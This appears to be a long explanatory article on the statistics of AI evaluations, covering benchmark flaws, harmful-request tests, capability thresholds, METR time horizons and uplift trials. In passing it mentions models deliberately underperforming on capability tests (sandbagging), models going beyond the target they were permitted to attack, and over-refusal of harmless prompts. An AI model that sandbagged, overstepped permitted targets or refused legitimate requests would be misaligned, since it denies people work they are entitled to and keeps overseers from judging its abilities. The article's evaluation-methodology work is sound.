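FrontierCode tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept. It was created by Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Graders score each solution against a list of criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one gets zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that five leading models from different developers, which had scored within 8 points of each other on the previous version, are spread over 21 points on the new one. The comparison in the table is less even than it looks, because Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on FrontierCode.

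Scores this far below 100% leave room for improvement, but they don't show that the tasks are sound. If 16.4% of a test's tasks are impossible, they account for about a third of the failures for a model that scores 49% and most of the failures for one that scores 81%. Faulty tasks are therefore hard to notice until models have solved most of the others.

Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark avoids several of the problems with SWE-bench. Its 113 tasks are new, so their fixes are not on the web, and its hand-written graders check what the code does instead of how it is written. Epoch AI reports scores based on four runs of the full set. At launch, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 54%. GPT-5.5's 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 is more than two standard errors even without pairing the results by task, but GPT-5.4's two-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 amounts to about two tasks.

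The newer tests also have faults. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating graders, reports an audit of several benchmarks. On 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks audited, the reference fix still received full marks after the auditors removed part of it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a result that the auditors had corrupted. Datacurve had earlier found that DeepSWE's graders accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time. The two findings are compatible because Datacurve examined solutions written by models, while the later auditors built incomplete ones to probe for gaps. Those gaps will inflate scores if models start submitting similarly incomplete fixes.

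## Safety tests in which models almost never fail

Developers aim for scores near 100% on a safety test, whereas on a coding benchmark such scores mean that they need a harder test. In a *harmful-request test*, a developer sends a model prompts that ask for help with acts such as fraud or violence, and a grader decides whether each answer gave that help. The best models now give a harmless answer more than 99% of the time on many of these tests. Developers publish the scores in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model before release.

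### Scores in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on 6,000 handwritten prompts, which the company ran in seven languages. Opus 4.6 gave harmless answers to 99.64% of the harmful requests, compared with 99.69% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The reported margins are ±0.05 and ±0.04 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

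Because scores on this test were already close to the maximum, Anthropic also wrote a harder one in English, with 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 areas. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% on these 70,000 prompts and Opus 4.5 scored 99.28%. With so many prompts, the 0.1-point difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic reviewed the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety. The two models differed more on 70,000 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, where Opus 4.5 wrongly refused 0.83% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful prompts, so readers need both rates to compare the models.

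In July, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model and three earlier ones all scored 100% on harmful requests about child safety. The table gives no margin or number of prompts for these results, and the usual formula would have given a margin of zero at that score. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a score of 99.90% on the same kind of test, with a margin of ±0.15, which extends past 100%. If the score came from two failures in 2,000 independent answers, an exact interval would run from 99.64% to 99.99%.

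OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on two ChatGPT models, uses deliberately difficult prompts based on real conversations because the company's standard tests had become relatively saturated. On hateful content, three of six recent models scored 100%, one scored 98.2% and two scored 96.5%. The update reports which differences were significant but gives no intervals or numbers of prompts. These scores would be consistent with zero, one and two failures in 57 prompts, and the scores on extremist content with three, four and five failures in 53.

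If the tests are that small and each model answered each prompt once, the six-item rule applies, and a new model would have to fail at least six more prompts than the old one, a drop of more than 10 points, before the drop could be significant. OpenAI's finding of no significant difference in these two categories would then be weak evidence that the new models are as safe as the old ones.

Scores from different cards are also hard to compare, because developers keep changing the tests. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 98.51% on harmful requests in its consumer app, the lowest of four models. In September, it reported 99.54% for the same model, the highest of four, and attributed such changes to routine updates of the evaluation. The 1.03-point increase was larger than the 0.69-point gap between the highest and lowest scores in the July table.

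### What a clean result rules out

If a model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* for medical researchers in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* The rule gives a slightly smaller upper limit than the exact intervals in the first section because it puts the whole 5% on one side.

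AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.58%, or 5,800 harmful answers per million such requests.

| Prompts, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 5.3% | 53,000 |
| 520 | 0.58% | 5,800 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
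| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They also refer to a million requests like those in the test, while most requests to chatbots are harmless.

### Telling a 1% failure rate from 0.5%

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than putting a limit on one. Suppose that the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. With separate, independent samples, the number of prompts each model needs for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is

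$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.014875}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}670$$

If the old model fails on about 1% of prompts and the new one on about 0.5%, then with about 4,700 prompts each, the old model would fail about 47 times and the new one about 23 times. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would be expected to fail about five and three times, and the new model could easily fail more often by chance.

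If both models answer the same prompts, and the new model fails only prompts that the old one also fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough. If their failures are unrelated, the paired comparison still needs about 4,700.

### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides in red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that could benefit from the view that fixed sets of prompts are not enough, but the main results follow from a short formula that anyone can check.

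The calculation compares two possibilities: that the model fails at some worrying rate $p$, or that it fails at half that rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result in the first case divided by the chance in the second:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher failure rate by this ratio gives the odds after the clean result. If the ratio is 1, the clean result is no evidence for either rate, and if it is near 0, the result is strong evidence for the lower rate.

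With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the higher rate was 50% likely before the test should still think it 44% likely after a clean result. With a worrying rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and the 50% falls to 7%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even the worse model would probably have passed.

The number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value $\tau$ is

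$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)} \approx \frac{-2\ln \tau}{p}$$

A model must pass 138 prompts in a row to halve the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. A model that fails 1% of the time passes all 138 with probability 0.99¹³⁸, or 25.0%, while one that fails 0.5% of the time does so with probability 0.995¹³⁸, or 50.1%, about twice as often. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, because a model with a 1% failure rate still passes one time in four.

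Kaur gives these sizes for stricter standards and rarer harms:

| Worrying failure rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much evidence of safety a model needs before release depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is a hundred times as bad, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, test results must lower the odds that it is unsafe from even to below 1 to 100 before release is the better choice.

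Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a developer could feasibly run. Even that many answers without a failure cannot halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that, for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The principle is sound, but the exact boundary depends on two of Kaur's choices. The first is the limit of 100,000 prompts, which is hardly fixed, since Anthropic's harder test already had 70,000 harmful prompts. The second is comparing a failure rate with half that rate. Halving the odds of a 1% rate takes 69 prompts without a failure when the alternative is a model that never fails, and 687 when it is a 0.9% rate.

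Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the safer model, because a model with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times. A single failure counts against the model only when the worrying failure rate is below about 0.27%, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper.

### The audit of eight test suites

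Kaur then applied the arithmetic to eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. None had 80% power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, even with a more lenient one-sided test. AdvBench had 22.6% power, and the largest suite, SafetyBench, had 59.3%. Four of the eight suites had at least 80% power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

The suites are better for setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Seven of the eight have at least 299 items, so a model that fails 1% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of passing every item in one of them. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 items, far more than any of the suites has.

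This audit uses only the size of each suite and assumed failure rates, without running any models, so it doesn't show which suites have better prompts. The suites also measure different things. For instance, XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many versions of one request. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

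$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Families of 25 reduce the figure to 153, and the rule of three then gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.58%. Kaur warns that putting an effective size into these formulas is only an approximation.

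Anthropic's test of 6,000 prompts in seven languages has the same problem. If its margin of ±0.05 points is an ordinary 95% interval, it would require about 55,000 independent answers, while 6,000 would give ±0.15. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted each translation as independent evidence. It also combined answers from two modes, one with longer reasoning, for a total of 14 answers per prompt. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the margin should be about 50% wider than printed.

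Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports failures on four of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each. Kaur points out that the failure rate per answer matters more than the rate per prompt, because users receive answers. The card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 sampled. The four prompts could have produced from four to 20 harmful answers, a rate between 0.2% and 1.2%.

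### Mistakes by the grader

When true failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 0.6% of prompts and model B to 0.3%, so B has a true lead of 0.3 points. On 10,000 prompts, the number of flagged answers depends on the grader:

| Grader | A's flagged answers | B's flagged answers | B's measured lead |
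|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 60 | 30 | 0.3 points |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers from both models | 110 | 80 | 0.3 points |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% of B's harmless answers and none of A's | 60 | 80 | −0.2 points |

In the second row, the safer model still leads, but 50 of B's 80 flagged answers are false alarms. The extra noise raises the number of prompts needed to detect the lead with 80% power from about 7,800 to 16,500 per model. In the third row, the safer model looks worse, and a larger test would not correct this.

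The third row is an extreme case, but graders can treat two models differently if one writes longer or more detailed refusals. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on harmful requests when Anthropic tested it without the instructions it gets in the consumer app, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic grades conservatively, and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. A different definition of harm might not count those answers as failures, which could have changed the gap.

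Graders can also miss harmful answers, and unlike false alarms, these misses can produce a clean result. If a grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, a clean result on 520 prompts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.72%.

### Test prompts and real use

A low failure rate on test prompts is a poor guide to the failure rate on a different mix of requests. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, since most people are not asking for anything harmful. A better comparison would use real malicious requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

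Tests that use longer conversations provide stronger evidence. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 scored 99.28% and Mythos 5 scored 99.67%. In simulated conversations on the same subject, Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout in only 69% (±9) of cases, and Mythos 5 in 54% (±14). Anthropic grades the two tests differently, so the drop does not measure how much less safe a model becomes in a long conversation. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on single requests and still have frequent problems in longer conversations. Anthropic's models did much better with the standard instructions they are given in the consumer app, and Opus 5 scored 90%.

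OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to make test prompts more realistic. The company took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use, had the new model write a new final answer for each, and used an automated grader to label the answers. It forecast that the grader would flag about 8.6 answers per 100,000 as harassment. To check the method, OpenAI simulated an older model's deployment and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. Across categories, they typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

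Replaying real conversations makes the test more realistic but failures much rarer. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms per 100,000, more than the harassment forecast. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

The company found a significant increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and a decrease in disallowed mental health answers, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories, so either change could be due to chance. Detecting the increase with 80% power, even at that level, would take about 185,000 conversations per model.

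### Common harms and rare ones

Harmful-request tests are still useful. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts only about one time in 200, so passing them all is strong evidence that a model's failure rate on similar prompts is below 1%. Kaur defends the tests on these grounds and considers it an overcorrection to dismiss them as worthless. The tests can also show that a new model does worse than earlier ones, which is why Anthropic kept running its nearly saturated tests.

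For rarer harms, a test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply can be more useful than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a campaign by skilled testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 answers with no failures to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate.

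A campaign with the same 90% success rate against unsafe models but an 85% rate against safe ones would be much less informative, because its failure would give a ratio of only 0.67. These percentages are illustrative. Real ones are hard to obtain because testers would have to measure how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptably safe one. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the testers send, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

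## Dangerous-capability tests and release decisions

Harmful-request tests measure how often a model gives dangerous help. A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could give that help, or do the harm itself, if it had no safeguards. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

### Capability thresholds

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what an ideal framework would contain. In it, the company states how much risk it will accept, sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the model would be too risky without more protection, and names the safeguards that a model at that level must have. If the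 safeguards are not ready, the company pauses development or deployment. In Anthropic's framework, for example, commitments on harm that a model might cause of its own accord take effect only once a model passes a capability threshold.

The published frameworks are looser than this. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria. The median company scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition, so nobody can check a test result against them. The scores cover written commitments, not what the companies do.

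### The burden of proof

A model below the threshold needs fewer safeguards, so a developer who wants to release it with fewer has to make an *inability argument*, which shows that an ability is absent or small. A small test makes a difference harder to show, which hindered the developer in most of the earlier cases but helps one making an inability argument.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of the tasks in some dangerous category. A new model completes 2 out of 10. Its score of 20% looks low, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 55.6%, so the test cannot rule out a true success rate of 50% or more. If the model had completed 20 out of 100, the interval would run from 12.7% to 29.2%, entirely below the threshold.

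Comparing the new model with its predecessor is even less reassuring, because under the six-item rule a rise from none of the ten tasks to five is not statistically significant. A developer could truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model even if the new one had gone from failing every task to reaching the threshold.

A test can also be large enough to show an improvement but too small to show that a problem is gone. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If the test had 25 scenarios, the models would differ on twelve, all in Astra's favor, giving an exact p-value of about 0.0005. The improvement would be clear, but Astra's true rate could still be as high as 11%.

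These intervals account only for the choice of tasks. A model may also score low because testers gave it poor tools or instructions, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), and adding more tasks corrects neither problem.

### What saturation takes away

Many dangerous-capability tests use tasks that are easier than causing the harm itself. A model that fails the easy tasks probably cannot do the harder ones, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much less informative, because the model may or may not be able to do the harder tasks. When models score near the ceiling, the test can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, just as an ordinary benchmark can no longer rank the best models.

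OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The result is good evidence that Astra has the skills the benchmark covers, but it sets no upper limit on what else the model can do, since a much more capable successor would get the same score.

### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes a widely cited measure of AI capability, the *50% time horizon*, which has also reached its ceiling. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

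METR first times people on its tasks. The set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from about one second to 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. This average suits quantities that vary by multiples, and for times of one hour and four hours it is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, so METR used an expert's figure instead.

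The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results by logistic regression. If $t$ is the length of a task, the curve is

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Fitting finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The chance of success is 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at four hours and $\beta$ at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

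GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it was estimated to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task therefore add little information about other tasks, as with repeated runs on the AIME.

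### Few long tasks at the frontier

The estimate depends most on tasks near the horizon, and there are few long ones. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that decided the rankings for much of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every two-to-four-hour task, which lowered the whole curve.

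With 14 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of that rate can be as large as 13 percentage points. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Its success rate therefore fell slowly as tasks got longer. Near the 50% horizon, doubling a task's length lowered the chance of success by only about 10 points, so a 10-point error in the measured success rate would change the estimated horizon by about a factor of two.

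*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

METR (2026) also examined how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
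|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | down to about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, very uncertain |

The 9-hour result is peculiar because better performance on easy tasks lowers the horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure there makes it shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. The drop to 7.2 hours came almost entirely from five public research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

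All these figures lie within the published interval, so the choice of analysis matters less than the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

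METR published an update with longer tasks in November, and its title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

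The growth trend is much better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction for errors in task lengths would lower them. An error that affects every model equally does not change the trend, but it can change the result when a developer compares one model with a fixed threshold.

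The same proportional increase in time horizon also reflects different amounts of improvement at different task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

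Test tasks also differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. For September, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The extrapolation is not a METR measurement, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But a threshold set in hours would mean very different things for the two kinds of work.

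### What the decisions rest on instead

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. In its May *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered models up to mid-July.

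Besides benchmark scores, the reviewers considered internal data on training, forecasts for a future model, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and their interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be read in several ways. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot weigh it for themselves.

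*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's best estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That interval is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled. METR also attributes most of the speed-up, but not all of it, to AI. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, whereas Naam, writing later in November, reports that the company said it would do so soon. The published estimate is consistent with both accounts.

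The August report also covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support very low.

### Uplift trials

A model that can explain a dangerous procedure may add little to what a search engine offers. Google asked experts to judge whether two of its Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This measured the quality of the answers, but not what a person could do with them. An *uplift trial* measures the effect on people by comparing a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that has only ordinary resources such as web search. For ethical reasons, the task has to be a safe stand-in for the dangerous one.

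Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) explain how to run such trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They add a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. Their main measure is the uplift ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern.

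They also criticise existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Small samples can miss large effects. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, a fivefold uplift. With ten people in each group, the expected numbers of successes are 0.5 and 2.5. If nobody succeeds without the model, at least five of the ten people with it must succeed for Fisher's exact test, the usual test for two small separate groups, to find a significant difference. About 95% of such trials would therefore find no significant difference, despite the fivefold uplift.

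Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power instead of the usual 80%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The sample-size formula from the previous section, with 1.645 in place of 0.84, gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.645)^2\,[\,0.05\times0.95+0.25\times0.75\,]}{(0.25-0.05)^2} \approx 77$$

people in each group, compared with about 46 for 80% power. Even this only makes the two errors equally likely, since a 5% significance level allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and 95% power allows a 5% chance of a miss. If a miss is much worse, the power should be higher still or the significance level more lenient.

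Under one proposal, researchers would run an equivalence test when a trial finds no significant difference. The test checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. Researchers would also register their plans in advance with a government AI safety institute. Access to the plans would be restricted because they could help someone cause harm.

The uplift ratio is a poor measure when few people succeed unaided. It becomes infinite if nobody succeeds unaided and someone succeeds with the model, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But in the ten-person example, the unaided group has no successes 60% of the time by chance. Even a useless model, which left the success rate at 5%, would produce an infinite ratio in about 24% of trials. Reporting the difference between the two success rates, with its interval,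 would avoid this problem.

Trials of this kind can take months, and developers release new models much more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift is high. Saturated benchmarks would undermine this, because once scores reach 100%, they cannot raise the predicted uplift for a more capable model. The safe tasks are another weakness. As an example standard, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safe task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained.

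### Should weak evidence trigger safeguards?

One view is that a developer who cannot rule out a dangerous ability should act as if the model has it. Vaccaro and colleagues' reasoning about misses and false alarms supports this, and Stelling and colleagues want safety margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The objection is that safeguards then depend on how poor the test is rather than what the model can do, which makes the threshold arbitrary. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing requests from legitimate researchers.

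The choice of rule can matter more than the data. Suppose that a framework had required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, one working week. The published results for Opus 4.6 would have supported either decision:

| Rule | Figure compared with 40 hours | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the test rules the ability out | 66 hours (upper end) | Yes |
| Act on the best estimate | 12 hours | No |
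| Act only once the ability is established | 5.3 hours (lower end) | No |

The three rules also give developers different incentives. If safeguards apply only once the ability is established, a developer can delay them by running a smaller test, which widens the interval and lowers its bottom end. If safeguards apply until the test rules the ability out, the developer has a reason to run a larger and harder test. This strongly favors the precautionary rule, at least where the harm would be irreversible.

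The rule stops being useful when a model saturates a test, because the test no longer provides a meaningful upper end to the interval, and the developer would have to add safeguards to every later model whatever its score. The developer then needs either a harder test or an argument that its safeguards would work even if the model has the dangerous ability. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave such choices open, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. If a company hasn't said beforehand which end of the interval counts, it can defend either decision after seeing the result.

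## Statistical practices for evaluations that inform deployment

In medical trials, researchers normally choose the decision rule and trial size before any results come in, so nobody can argue afterwards about which end of an interval counts. AI evaluators have begun to adopt similar habits. Miller's 2024 paper on error bars set out the basic formulas, and in 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a statistical report, several drafts and a plan for private tests. Most of this work concerns the uncertainty in a score. Evaluators also need what medical researchers have used for decades, a margin that sets the smallest lead that would change a decision.

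### Questions that share a passage

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests translate one problem into several languages. Such related items, like near-copies of a safety prompt, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for this.

To compare two models, let $d_i$ be 1 if only B is right on item $i$, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values, $\bar d$, is B's lead. With $n$ items in groups $g$, the clustered standard error of the lead is

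$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The formula subtracts B's losses from its wins within each group, then squares the result. In the 500-item example from the first section, B won 15 items and lost 10. If those 25 items all belong to different passages, the standard error is 1.0 point, as before. If they belong to five passages, and B won all five questions on three of them while A won all five on the other two, the standard error is 2.2 points, more than twice B's one-point lead.

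Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured the effect on the scores of the company's models. The last column below converts each clustered standard error into the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
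| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was a rare early example of published confidence intervals, but Miller points out that it used the ordinary formula on reading tests, so its intervals for those tests are probably too narrow.

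Miller also suggests that developers publish the correlation between two models' item scores. Anyone could then combine it with the models' separate standard errors to calculate the paired standard error of the lead, as with Dice scores. In the 500-item example, the correlation is 0.64, which gives a paired standard error of 1.0 point, compared with 1.7 points unpaired. Publishing the item-by-item results would also let readers check for clusters and faulty items.

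### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators don't always want to generalize beyond the items on the test, so the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the similar items that the benchmark could have included.

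Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different intervals. Ten runs of a small DeepSeek model on the 30 AIME questions from 2024 measured its benchmark accuracy to within about 3 points, but its generalized accuracy only to within about 14.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which separates how able a model is from how difficult each item is. In the simplest version, the chance $p$ that a model with ability $a$ correctly answers an item with difficulty $b$ is given by

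$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b$$

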